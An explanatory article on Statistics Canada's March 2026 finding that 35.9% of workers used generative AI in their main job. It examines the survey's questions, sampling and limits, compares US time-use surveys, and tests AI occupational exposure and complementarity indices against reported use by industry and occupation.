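# Statistics Canada's finding that one in three Canadian workers used generative AI

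## What did Statistics Canada find, and how did it ask?

In March 2026, 35.9% of Canadian workers reported using generative AI tools in their main job or business in the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, published the figure on 30 July 2026 in a release titled *Use of generative artificial intelligence tools among Canadian workers, March 2026*. Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini that produces text, images, code or other content on request.

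According to Statistics Canada's *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (2026), the agency's digest of that week's publications, the same release also showed that 93.4% of workers were aware of generative AI and 41.6% had used at least one AI or automation technology at work over the year. The 41.6% includes generative AI users, so by subtraction, 5.7% of workers had used another technology on the list but not generative AI. About 86% of the people who reported using any of these technologies reported using generative AI.

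Statistics Canada described the result as "just over one in three", which news outlets shortened to one in three, as in Global News' *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI tools, StatCan says* (2026). The difference between a third and 35.9% is 2.6 percentage points, or more than half a million Canadian workers.

### The Labour Force Survey and its supplement

Statistics Canada collected the answers through the Labour Force Survey (LFS), a monthly household survey. The LFS has supplied Canada's official unemployment rate since 1945, according to the agency's *Adapting to change*, a technical paper on response rates. Its *Guide to the Labour Force Survey* describes the LFS as the only source of monthly estimates of total employment, including self-employment. *Labour Force Survey, March 2026* (2026) puts the monthly sample at approximately 65,000 households and over 100,000 respondents.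 The reference week for that edition was 15 to 21 March.

Statistics Canada asked about AI in a short supplement to the regular LFS interview. The supplement has run in most months since 2022, on changing topics such as intentions to leave a job, childcare, commuting and digital platform work. Generative AI use at work first appears under March 2026 in the agency's *List of topics in the Monthly Supplement to the Labour Force Survey* (2026), alongside career prospects and the lowest wage a person would accept. The agency asked households the same AI questions again in the September edition of its *Labour Market Indicators* (2026).

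Only part of the LFS sample receives a supplement. *Labour Force Survey initiatives under Statistics Canada's Disaggregated Data Action Plan* (Pantel and Camara, 2024) describes the design as of 2022. Each household stays in the LFS for six months, and the agency replaces one sixth of the sample every month. To limit the burden on respondents, it gives the monthly supplement only to households in their second to fifth month, which make up two thirds of the sample. Statisticians then fill in some missing answers with estimated values (imputation) and adjust the weights so that the smaller group represents the whole population. If the agency kept to this design in March 2026, roughly 43,000 households were due to receive the AI questions.

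### The questions

The March questionnaire, Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), has seven questions on AI. The first asks whether respondents are aware of tools "used for generating human-like text, images, computer code and more", which is the only definition of generative AI in the published text. Three of the four possible answers begin with yes, and the weakest of these is being aware of the tools without having a good understanding of their use. The 93.4% presumably combines these three answers, so it measures how many people have heard of the technology. A second question asks how familiar respondents are with ways the tools could apply to their current work. The share here is far lower, at 51.5%, according to *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026), an article in a University of Calgary student newspaper.

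In the third question, which produced the headline figure, respondents say whether they used any of several "AI or automation technologies" as part of their main job or business in the last 12 months. The options are generative AI tools, natural language processing, voice recognition software, machine learning, "other" and none of the above. The remaining questions cover how often people currently use generative AI at work, for what proportion of their tasks, how often they use it outside work, and why some don't use it at work.

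This list is shorter than the one Statistics Canada had used before. *Workplace artificial intelligence use*, the agency's June 2026 study, uses data from the Canadian Survey on Working Conditions (CSWC), which the agency conducted from September 2024 to July 2025. Respondents chose from nine named technologies, most of which had a help text. The table lists each technology, the average share of workers who reported it, and what happened to its category in March 2026.

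| Technology in the CSWC | Help text, abridged | Share of workers, 2024–25 | Named in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini | 22.1% | Yes |
| Natural language processing | Autocomplete, language checking, translation | 10.7% | Yes |
| Voice recognition software | Google Assistant, Siri, Alexa, Cortana | 6.1% | Yes |
| Machine learning | Tools that automate prediction or classification of data | 4.9% | Yes |
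| Machine vision or image recognition | Software that analyses images or videos | 2.7% | No |
| Robotics | None | 2.0% | No |
| Automated storage and retrieval | Machines that store and fetch warehouse items | 1.6% | No |
| Augmented reality | Digital information laid over the user's view | 1.1% | No |
| Automated guided vehicles | Self-driving vehicles | 0.8% | No |

A worker who operated a robot in 2026 could therefore choose only "other". Few people reported any of the five dropped categories in the CSWC, so dropping them probably had little effect on the 41.6% figure. The generative AI category kept its name, but the published March questionnaire does not include the product names that the CSWC gave as examples. However, the March respondents answered two questions about generative AI before they reached the list, which may have helped them recognise what the term covered.

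The 41.6% is also a loose figure because it can include someone whose only "AI or automation technology" was autocomplete on a phone or a voice assistant that dialled a customer. If everyone had counted such tools, the share should have been much higher, since a great many people who write at work have autocomplete switched on. Yet only 10.7% of workers in the CSWC reported using natural language processing, even though autocomplete was listed as an example. People seem to report the tools they think of as AI and leave out those they now see as ordinary software.

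The same error can affect answers about generative AI, though to a lesser extent. People know when they type a request into ChatGPT, but they may or may not count reading the machine-written summary above a page of search results, or accepting a sentence that an email program offers, and the wording of the question does not make clear whether they should. The categories also overlap. The CSWC lists translation as an example of natural language processing, but a worker can also ask a chatbot to translate. Statistics Canada acknowledges in the June study that some of the categories are closely related and may rest on similar technology.

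### What counts as use

"Workers" here means people who were employed during the March reference week. Roach (2026) specifies in *Putting AI to work*, a commentary for the Alberta bank ATB Financial, that they include the self-employed, and Liang gives the age range as 15 to 69. A programmer who used a coding assistant every day until being laid off in February, and was still out of work in March, would not be in the 35.9%.

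The question covers only use in a worker's "main job or business", which excludes use in second jobs, at school and at home. A student who writes essays with a chatbot but doesn't use one in a weekend café job counts as a non-user, as does a nurse who uses the tools only for a catering business on the side. The employer doesn't have to provide, permit or know about the tool, so someone who pastes a work email into a free personal chatbot account counts as a user.

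The 12-month window reaches back to about March 2025, and a single occasion within it is enough. Suppose that a bookkeeper asked ChatGPT to reword one letter in May 2025, disliked the result and never went back. Suppose also that a software developer has had a coding assistant open all day, every working day, and consults it hourly. Both answer yes to the question about the last 12 months, and each adds exactly one person to the numerator. In a sample of 1,000 workers with 359 users, Statistics Canada would report 35.9% if all 359 resembled the bookkeeper, and 35.9% if all of them resembled the developer. (The actual users lie in between: a quarter of them, 24.9%, reported only minimal use.)

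The follow-up questions only partly resolve the bookkeeper's case. They cover how often the person "currently" uses generative AI at work, and the least frequent answer available is a few times a year, although the parallel question on use outside work offers "never". Someone who tried a tool once at work and gave it up therefore has no accurate answer, and people who have stopped are hard to tell apart from people who rarely use the tools. The 35.9% is best read as the share of workers who used generative AI on the job at least once within a year. The share using it in any given week of March 2026 must have been lower.

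These findings are self-reported, and Statistics Canada did not check them against software logs or employers' records. Some workers may not report using a tool their employer forbids, and others may claim familiarity with AI that they lack because it is fashionable. The March questions do not allow an estimate of either effect.

### Who answered, and how precise is the figure?

The LFS covers people aged 15 and over who usually live in Canada, including refugee claimants and people on work or study permits. It excludes people living on reserves, full-time members of the regular Armed Forces and people living in institutions. The national figures also omit Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut. *Interpreting population totals from the Labour Force Survey* notes that Statistics Canada uses a different method in the territories and reports their results separately. All these groups are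 small relative to the employed population of the ten provinces, so including them would barely change the national percentage, even if none of their members used generative AI.

A more serious problem is proxy answers, which one person gives on behalf of another. In the regular LFS, one knowledgeable person answers for everybody in the dwelling, and in a technical paper on wage data Statistics Canada put the share of information collected by proxy at about half. The March supplement also begins with the choice of a household member to complete it "on behalf of the entire household". A father can usually say whether his daughter has a job and in which industry, but he is much less likely to know that she used Copilot to summarise a contract last June. Proxy answers may therefore lower the figure, though a respondent who is unsure can also guess yes.

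Non-response adds further uncertainty. The LFS response rate, the proportion of selected households that complete an interview, fell slowly from 2010 to 2019. According to Statistics Canada's *Ensuring that the Labour Force Survey remains the cornerstone*, it fell further during the pandemic because the agency suspended face-to-face interviews from April 2020 until the fall of 2022. Weighting can correct for having too few young men from Toronto in the sample, for example, but not for any difference in AI use between those who answer surveys and those who do not.

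The weekly review gives no response rate for the AI questions, no count of the workers they cover, no proxy share and no margin of error. The sampling error can be roughly estimated. Four sixths of 100,000 respondents, multiplied by the employment rate of 60.6%, is about 40,000 workers. For a simple random sample of size *n* and a proportion *p*, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.359 and *n* = 40,000, this comes to ±0.5 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because the LFS is not a simple random sample, members of one household tend to resemble each other, and some households will have skipped the supplement. Even if it were double, it would be only one point. The last round of the much smaller CSWC had a margin of about two points. Sampling error is probably the smallest source of error in the figure. Differences in how respondents understand "generative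 AI tools", and gaps in what they know about the working habits of the people they live with, could each shift it by more.

### How many people is that?

In March 2026, 21,051,400 people were working in Canada, according to The Canadian Press' *National employment numbers for March from Statistics Canada, at a glance* (2026). If 35.9% of them used generative AI, there were 7.56 million users. This is slightly too high, because the employment total includes everyone aged 15 and over, while the AI figure covers only those up to 69. If 2% of workers were 70 or older, the number of users would fall by about 150,000, to 7.4 million. A reasonable estimate is about 7.5 million, and each percentage point of error in the survey would change it by about 210,000.

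By the same arithmetic, around 8.8 million people had used at least one AI or automation technology at work, including 1.2 million who had not used generative AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 64.1% of workers had not used generative AI on the job, which is about 13.5 million people.

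## How much of their work do users do with generative AI?

Most Canadian workers who use generative AI tools use them for a minority of their tasks. In March 2026, Statistics Canada asked users what proportion of their tasks they used the tools for. According to Roach, 24.9% said they used them for almost no tasks, 63.5% for some but not most, 8.0% for most, and 3.6% for almost all or all.

These are percentages of users. Multiplying each by 0.359, the share of workers who used generative AI, gives the percentage of all workers. The last column gives the number of users in each group, based on the estimate of 7.5 million users in total.

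| Tasks done with generative AI | Share of users | Calculation | Share of all workers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 24.9% | 24.9 × 0.359 | 8.9% | 1.9 million |
| Some but not most | 63.5% | 63.5 × 0.359 | 22.8% | 4.8 million |
| Most | 8.0% | 8.0 × 0.359 | 2.9% | 600,000 |
| Almost all or all | 3.6% | 3.6 × 0.359 | 1.3% | 270,000 |

About 4 workers in 100 (2.9% + 1.3% = 4.2%) use generative AI for at least most of their tasks. About 15 times as many did not use it at work at all during the year.

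The top two categories add up to 11.6% of users, not of all respondents, and they describe the proportion of tasks, not the number of days. The technology site MobileSyrup, in *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI*, instead reported that 11.9% of respondents made broad use of the tools and used them daily. The article's subheading puts the share using AI for everything at "just under 4 per cent of people", but the share of all workers is 1.3%.

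### What the task scale does not measure

Respondents decided for themselves what counts as a task, and the scale gives every task the same weight. A translator might divide her job into translating, invoicing and answering clients. If she uses generative AI only for translating, that is one task in three, so she belongs under "some but not most", even if translating takes up 30 hours of her week. An office manager who has a chatbot polish a dozen kinds of short message could truthfully answer "most", even if he uses it for less than an hour a week.

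The scale also gives no information about the importance of the tasks or the quality of the results. A worker who gets a faulty summary and passes it on counts the same as one who gets a good summary.

The scale also doesn't show how often people use the tools. The Utah broadcaster KSL reported that in a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers, 12% used AI daily in their job. Roughly a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. If everyone in that last group counts as a user, about half of users used AI less than a few times a week.

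The largest category is also the vaguest, because "some but not most" can mean anything from one task in ten to nearly half. Suppose that "almost no tasks" means 2% of a person's tasks, "most" means 70% and "almost all or all" means 95%. If the middle group uses generative AI for 10% of its tasks, Canadian workers as a whole use it for about 6% of theirs. If the middle group uses it for 40%, the overall share is about 13%. The percentages for each category are guesses, but the calculation shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the 63.5% of users in the middle group.

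### US surveys that measure time

The March questions did not cover hours of use. The most detailed evidence on time comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used it to track generative AI since August 2024.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's latest rounds, each with about 5,000 respondents. The respondents come from a commercial panel whose members take surveys for payment, so they are not a random sample of the population. The researchers set quotas for age, education, income and other characteristics, and weight the answers to match the US government's labour force survey. People who join online panels may still be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education. However, the researchers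 found that their figures for ChatGPT use agreed closely with those from a survey that recruited people by random postal address.

In May 2026, 45% of workers in the survey said they used generative AI for their job. In The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives three narrower measures for the second quarter of 2026:

- 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week.
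- Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours.
- It saved them time equal to 2.2% of all work hours.

The hours figure is approximate because users report their time in ranges. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, explains that users report whether they used the tools on one workday, more than one, or every workday. They also report how long they actively used them on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The researchers calculate the lowest and highest totals consistent with these answers and take the midpoint.

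Someone who works five eight-hour days and uses generative AI on "more than one" day for "one to four hours" could be using it for anywhere from 2 hours a week (one hour on two days) to 16 hours (four hours on four days). The midpoint is 9 hours. For the whole workforce in late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming could only estimate that people used generative AI during 1% to 5% of work hours.

The estimate of time saved comes from asking people who used the tools in the past week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without them, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes. Few workers have timed themselves with and without the tools, so the answers are impressions. Time saved is also not the same as extra output, since a worker may spend a free half-hour on another report, on checking the first one or on a longer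 break.

### How 39% of workers become 6% of hours

In a group of 100 workers with 40-hour weeks, about 39 used generative AI last week. If those 39 used it for 6.3% of the group's 4,000 hours, that makes 252 hours, or about 6.4 hours per user. This is 16% of a user's week, equivalent to a little over two hours on each of three days.

The savings are even smaller because a person who spends an hour with a chatbot does not save the whole hour. The group saved about 87 of its 4,000 hours, or 2.2%. That is 2.2 hours per user, or 52 minutes per worker across all 100.

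Reported time savings vary widely around the average of 2.2 hours. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), a note from a US technology policy think tank, gives results from the November 2024 round. Among people who had used the tools in the past week, 20.5% reported saving four hours or more, and among daily users 33.5% did. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, only about one in ten of those who used the tools on a single day of the week reported saving that much. The bank also reports an average saving of about 2.2 hours from this early research, so the fifth of users who saved at least four hours must have accounted for more than a third of all the time saved.

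Bick and colleagues use a simple model to show how such figures translate into productivity across the economy. The gain in productivity is the sum, over all tasks *t*, of *ω*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *g*ₜ. Here *ω*ₜ is the task's share of all work, *a*ₜ is the share of people doing the task who use generative AI for it, and *g*ₜ is how much more productive it makes them. Suppose that report writing is 5% of all work, half of the people who write reports use generative AI for it, and they become 20% more productive at it. This would raise productivity across the economy by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5%.

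In practice *a*ₜ is usually well below a half. To measure it, Bick and colleagues showed each respondent the ten most important tasks of their occupation, and asked which ones they performed and which ones generative AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used generative AI for something. But in fewer than 3% of the detailed tasks did most of the people who performed the task use AI for it, and the share was never above 70%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow", which also fits the Canadian answers.

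The US averages give a rough upper limit for Canada. If the 35.9% of Canadian workers who used generative AI had all used it in the same week, and as much as American users did, the tools would have been used in 5.8% of Canadian work hours and saved 2.0%. The real figures are probably lower, because some of these workers use the tools only a few times a year.

### Limited value or an early stage?

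Light use may mean that the tools are not yet very useful to most people who try them. Friesen (2026) interpreted the Canadian results this way in *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey*, under a headline that AI "still has to prove its place". There is a good case for this view, since ChatGPT had been public for more than three years by March 2026 and costs little to try. If it helped with most office tasks, more than 11.6% of users would probably use it for most of their tasks.

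In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of use among people who use generative AI at work were flat from November 2024 to May 2026, although the tools improved a great deal in that time. The FRED Blog, using the same survey, says that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily". The figures on time saved fit the first finding better. Total time saved rose from 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, but each user saved about 2.2 hours a week in both periods, so nearly all of the increase came from having more users.

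The other possibility is that light use is normal while a general-purpose tool spreads. Most people start with one or two obvious uses and find others later, and employers take time to reorganise work around a new technology. Bick and colleagues found that workers adopted generative AI about as fast as they had the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers how many people used each technology, not how much of their work they did with it.

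Flat average hours are also consistent with this view. Suppose 30 users average 6 hours a week. Eighteen months later, they average 7 hours, but 15 new users average 4. The overall average is still 6 hours, even though every original user may have increased their use.

There is some direct evidence that people use generative AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Bick and colleagues compared users in the same occupation who performed the same number of tasks. Those who had already been using generative AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users, in a survey where workers reported 4.7 tasks on average. Some of this gap must exist because enthusiasts tend to start early and would use the tools widely anyway.

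The researchers therefore tried a second comparison, based on the tasks in each person's job. For example, two administrators might both schedule meetings, but only one might also prepare research reports, a task for which many people use AI. If using AI for reports teaches skills that carry over, the report writer should be more likely to use it for scheduling too. The data fit this pattern. Within broad occupational groups, a 10-point increase in use across a worker's other tasks went with an increase of about 5.5 points for the task in question. The estimate depends on the assumption that people who are keen on AI do not end up in jobs with more of the tasks for which many people use it. That is doubtful within groups as broad as "management", and narrower groups left too little variation to test.

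Angus Reid's poll *Canadians & AI* (2026) also found that the share of people using AI several times a day rose between October 2025 and February 2026, both at work and in private life, while overall use barely changed, from 68% to 70%. Four months is a short period, but we would expect this pattern if people were still learning what the tools are good for.

The evidence slightly favours the view that light use is an early stage, but it does not show how far use will eventually deepen. Following the same workers for a year or two would help most to settle the question. If people who used generative AI for almost no tasks in 2026 used it for many in 2027, their light use was an early stage. If they used it no more than before, or stopped, while better tools became available, limited value would be the better explanation. The study would also need to measure output or completion times, ideally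 against similar workers without access to the tools, because a better tool may finish the same job in less time and hours of use alone could therefore mislead.

The LFS in its present form cannot show how individual workers' use changes, because everyone who answered the AI questions in March had left the sample by the time Statistics Canada repeated them in September. A larger share of heavy users in September could mean that the same people were using AI for more of their work or that the mix of users had changed. The agency also asks only non-users why they don't use AI. It could learn more by asking the 24.9% why they don't use the tools for more of their work, since "I tried and the results were poor" and "I haven't tried" would have opposite implications.

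## Which industries and occupations use it most, and was this predicted?

Generative AI use at work is about four times as common in some Canadian industries as in others. Liang reports that 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used it in the year to March 2026. This industry includes law, accounting, engineering and consulting firms, and software developers. Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing came next at 59.2%, followed by educational services at 53.0%. The lowest shares were in transportation and warehousing (21.1%), agriculture (17.5%), and accommodation and food services (16.3%).

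Use varies even more by occupation. According to Roach, 14.7% of tradespeople and transport and equipment operators used generative AI, compared with 75.1% of managers. Roach does not say which managers this includes. Canada's current occupational classification has a separate top-level category for legislators and senior managers, and groups most other managers, such as those who run a shop or a building site, with the field they manage. The 75.1% could therefore cover either a small group of executives or managers of every kind.

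For about two decades, most labour economists expected new technology to transform routine and manual jobs and to have less effect on people with degrees. Researchers who studied AI specifically came to a different view before ChatGPT existed, and Statistics Canada used their work to sort occupations into three groups when it reported the March results. Because the method predates the survey, the results can be used to test it.

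### How the index works

The method starts from an exposure score, which measures how much the abilities an occupation requires overlap with what AI can do. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) introduced the score in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They selected ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognising instrumental tracks in music. They then used a crowdsourced survey to rate how closely each application is related to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. The abilities come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each of more than 800 occupations requires.

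The exposure of an ability *j* is the sum of its ten ratings, *A*ⱼ = Σₖ *x*ₖⱼ, where *x*ₖⱼ is the rating for application *k*. Oral comprehension, for example, has a rating of 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition, according to Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. Its total adds the other eight ratings to these two. The exposure of an occupation *i* is then a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

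exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼᵢ × *I*ⱼᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (*L*ⱼᵢ × *I*ⱼᵢ)

Here *L*ⱼᵢ is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I*ⱼᵢ is how important it is. Suppose there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 7 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 4. If their weights (*L* × *I*) in an occupation are 16 and 4, the occupation scores (7 × 16 + 4 × 4) ÷ 20, or 6.4. If the weights are reversed, it scores 4.6.

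Felten and his co-authors deliberately left open whether AI would help the people in an exposed occupation or replace them. Pizzinelli and colleagues, whose paper the International Monetary Fund published, tried to separate the two cases by adding a measure of complementarity, or how likely AI is to assist the worker. They reasoned that a society will hesitate to let AI work unsupervised where errors have grave consequences, for instance, and that long training gives people more opportunity to learn to work with it. From O*NET they chose 11 descriptions of working conditions and one of training, and combined them into six components:

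- Communication: face-to-face contact and public speaking.
- Responsibility: for outcomes and for other people's health.
- Physical conditions: work outdoors and close to other people.
- Criticality: the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions.
- Routine: how little of the job machines already do, and how unstructured it is.
- Skills: the preparation a job requires, on a five-step scale multiplied by 20.

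Each component has a score of up to 100. Complementarity, *θ*, is the average of the six scores divided by 100, so an invented job with scores of 60, 80, 70, 75, 55 and 80 has a *θ* of 0.70. In the US data, *θ* ranged from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. Lawyers and telemarketers had similar exposure, but lawyers had far higher complementarity.

Pizzinelli and colleagues then reduced each occupation's exposure according to its complementarity:

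adjusted exposureᵢ = exposureᵢ × (1 − *w* × (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₘᵢₙ))

*θ*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Complementarity has no effect when *w* = 0 and its full effect when *w* = 1. A high adjusted score indicates a greater risk that AI will replace workers in that occupation than in others.

### The Canadian estimates

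At Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Morissette (2024) applied the index to the 2016 and 2021 censuses in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada*. They matched the US scores to 490 Canadian occupations. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure score was above the median across these occupations (about 6.0), and as highly complementary if its complementarity score was above the median (about 0.6). They put all low-exposure occupations in one group, since complementarity matters little where AI has few uses. Among employees aged 18 to 64 in May 2021, 29% had jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, 31% had jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, and 40% had jobs with low exposure.

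Nursing and computing jobs both have above-median exposure, but only nursing has above-median complementarity, so they fall into different groups. In 2021, professional nurses had an average exposure of 6.17 and a complementarity of 0.700. Computer and information systems professionals, who include programmers, had scores of 6.59 and 0.552.

The adjusted scores come from the same figures. Mehdi and Morissette set *w* to 1, and their results imply a *θ*ₘᵢₙ of about 0.348:

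- Nurses: 6.17 × (1 − (0.700 − 0.348)) = 4.00
- Computer professionals: 6.59 × (1 − (0.552 − 0.348)) = 5.25

Before the adjustment, computer professionals are 7% more exposed than nurses. Afterwards the difference is 31%.

The three groups, however, depend only on whether each of the two original scores is above or below its median, not on the adjusted score. A small change in a score can therefore move some occupations to another group. Professionals in business and finance, such as accountants, have an average complementarity of 0.590, and all of them fall in the low-complementarity group. If O*NET placed their jobs one step higher on its five-step scale of preparation, that component would rise by 20 points and *θ* by 0.033, to 0.623. This would put the average accountant in the same group as doctors and teachers.

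The medians also limit what we can learn from the finding that 60% of employees are in highly exposed jobs. Half of all occupations count as highly exposed by definition, and the share of employees is above half only because those occupations employ more people. If AI became twice as closely related to every ability, every exposure score and the median would double, and the 60% would not change. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that their scores rank occupations against each other and cannot provide a headline count of exposed workers.

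### Did people in exposed jobs use it more?

The table shows the three groups alongside results from the March 2026 survey. The last column is each group's share of employees multiplied by its rate of use.

| Group | Examples | Share of employees, 2021 | Used generative AI, March 2026 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | Doctors, nurses, teachers, engineers | 29% | 53.8% | 15.6 points |
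| High exposure, low complementarity | Office support, accounting, software development, retail sales | 31% | 45.9% | 14.2 points |
| Low exposure | Skilled trades, service jobs, first responders | 40% | 14.2% | 5.7 points |

The contributions add up to 35.5%, close to the 35.9% that Statistics Canada published for all workers. The shares come from 2021 and leave out self-employed people, so an exact match would be a coincidence. *Adoption Ready*, a separate study of public sector jobs by the Dais, a Toronto policy institute, puts 27% of the overall workforce in exposed jobs with high complementarity and 29% in exposed jobs with low complementarity. Those shares give a similar total of 34.1%.

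About half of workers in exposed jobs (49.7%) used generative AI, 3.5 times the rate in low-exposure jobs. Low-exposure jobs accounted for 40% of employees but only 16% of users. Complementarity made much less difference than exposure, with a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the two exposed groups. The gap between men and women within the low-complementarity group was larger, at 11.7 points according to Canadian HR Reporter.

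Even so, a worker's group is a poor guide to whether they use the tools. Based on the shares in the table, guessing that nobody used generative AI would be right for 64.5% of workers. Guessing that only those in exposed, high-complementarity jobs used it would be right for 66.7%. The improvement is small because close to half of the workers in each exposed group used it.

### Which industries fit the index?

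Mehdi and Morissette also estimated how each industry's employees divide among the three groups. If use depended only on a worker's group, an industry's rate of use would follow from its mix of jobs. In professional, scientific and technical services, 57% of employees had exposed jobs with low complementarity, 35% had exposed jobs with high complementarity, and 8% had low-exposure jobs. The expected rate is 0.57 × 45.9% + 0.35 × 53.8% + 0.08 × 14.2%, or 46.1%. The table shows the same calculation for the other industries. It combines finance and insurance with real estate, weighted by employment, to match the survey's category. The census figures for agriculture also include forestry and fishing.

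| Industry | Average exposure score, 2021 | Use expected from job mix | Use reported, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 6.46 | 46.1% | 65.6% |
| Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing | 6.49 | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Educational services | 6.38 | 48.8% | 53.0% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 5.88 | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Agriculture | 5.71 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
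| Accommodation and food services | 5.77 | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The expected rates use the survey's own results for the three groups, so they are not true forecasts. They show how much of the difference between industries comes from the kinds of jobs in them. They correctly separate the three industries with high use from the three with low use, but rank the top three in reverse order. Education has the highest expected rate because so many teachers are in the high-complementarity group, but its actual rate is the lowest of the three. The original exposure scores, which ignore complementarity, correctly put education third. Adding complementarity to exposure seems to help little in predicting who uses generative AI, and may even make the predictions worse.

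Use also varies more between industries than their mix of jobs can explain. It is 19.5 percentage points above the expected rate in professional services and 5.1 points below it in transportation. An office administrator in a consulting firm is probably more likely to use generative AI than one in a trucking company, perhaps because colleagues use it or the employer pays for it.

Nearly all tradespeople and transport and equipment operators had low-exposure jobs in 2021, which gives an expected rate of generative AI use of 14.8%, almost the same as the 14.7% that Roach reports. Managers used it far more than expected. Because 87% of them are in exposed, high-complementarity jobs, their expected rate is about 51%, but the reported rate is 75.1%. If the 75.1% covers all managers, who made up 11% of employees in 2021, they account for nearly a quarter of Canada's users.

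The prediction most clearly failed in retail. About 60% of retail employees had exposed jobs in 2021, the same as in the workforce as a whole, so use in retail should be about average. But HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year*, an article on Statistics Canada's earlier survey, reports that 9% of retail workers used generative AI in 2024–25, compared with 22% of all workers. Part of the explanation is that every salesperson counts as highly exposed, even though the occupation's exposure score of 6.08 is barely above the median.

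A more basic reason is that the exposure score measures abilities, and it counts oral comprehension the same way whether a person uses it on a shop floor or in a video call. A salesperson helping a customer choose boots needs abilities that AI also has, but has no convenient moment to type a request. Someone already working on a computer can open the tool in another window.

Whether a job can be done from home might therefore predict use almost as well as the exposure score. Mehdi and Morissette found that 98% of employees whose jobs can be done from home were in the exposed groups, compared with 28% of other employees. By their figures, the two ways of dividing the workforce match for about 83% of employees. Exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing and shop sales, are a useful test. If use is much lower in those jobs than in exposed desk jobs, the exposure score is partly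 an indirect measure of computer work. The 9% figure for retail suggests that it is.

### Was it a prediction?

The exposure score predicted the kinds of jobs in which people would take up generative AI, and did so better than the older research on automation would have. Mehdi and Morissette compared their groups with earlier estimates of which Canadian employees faced a high risk of automation. Among employees at high risk, 60% were in jobs with low exposure to AI, compared with 18% of those at low risk. If we apply the March rates of use to these groups, we get about 27% for employees at high risk of automation and 44% for those at low risk.

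Mehdi and Morissette describe their estimates as experimental and largely about what is technically feasible, and the index was never meant to predict use. They note that employers may have financial, legal or institutional reasons not to adopt AI, and that exposed workers are not necessarily at risk of losing their jobs. The March survey counts anyone who used a tool at least once in a year. Together, the index and the survey show that people try generative AI where it overlaps with their work, but not that it has changed those jobs.

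The age of the scores is another problem. The ten applications of AI include playing video games and recognising instrumental tracks, but have no separate entry for writing computer code or carrying out a long series of steps on a computer, both of which AI systems now do well. The original score also gives strategy games as much weight as language modelling. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) tested whether this weighting mattered by recalculating the scores using language modelling alone. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

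This is good evidence that the weights matter little to the overall ranking, although telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors as the most exposed occupation. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because both versions rely on the same abilities and crowdsourced ratings. Pizzinelli and colleagues compared the original score with measures that other researchers had built differently. Most agreed with it to some degree, but one, by the economists Briggs and Kodnani, was negatively correlated with it. Briggs and Kodnani had judged by hand which work activities AI could do, instead of starting from abilities.

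The complementarity measure is likely to become outdated sooner than the exposure measure. It rests partly on a judgement about what people will allow AI to do without supervision, and Pizzinelli and colleagues expected that judgement to change as the technology became more accurate and more trusted. Lowering *w* in their formula can reflect this change, but Statistics Canada's three groups do not depend on *w*. A doctor's job therefore stays in the high-complementarity group even if patients become willing to accept a diagnosis from a machine. The index also does not cover advances in robotics, which could affect many of the jobs it now ranks as least exposed.

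Another objection is that an occupation is too broad a unit. Mehdi and Morissette give the example of programmers in two regions, some of whom write code all day while others spend part of it talking with their team. Both groups get the same score. The scores also assume that a Canadian job involves the same work as its American counterpart, which is reasonable for two such similar economies. But the work within an occupation also changes over time, and fixed scores miss this. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages*, which uses international surveys of adults' skills and tasks, found that exposure had risen in high-income countries mainly because tasks within occupations had changed, rather than because people had moved into more exposed occupations.

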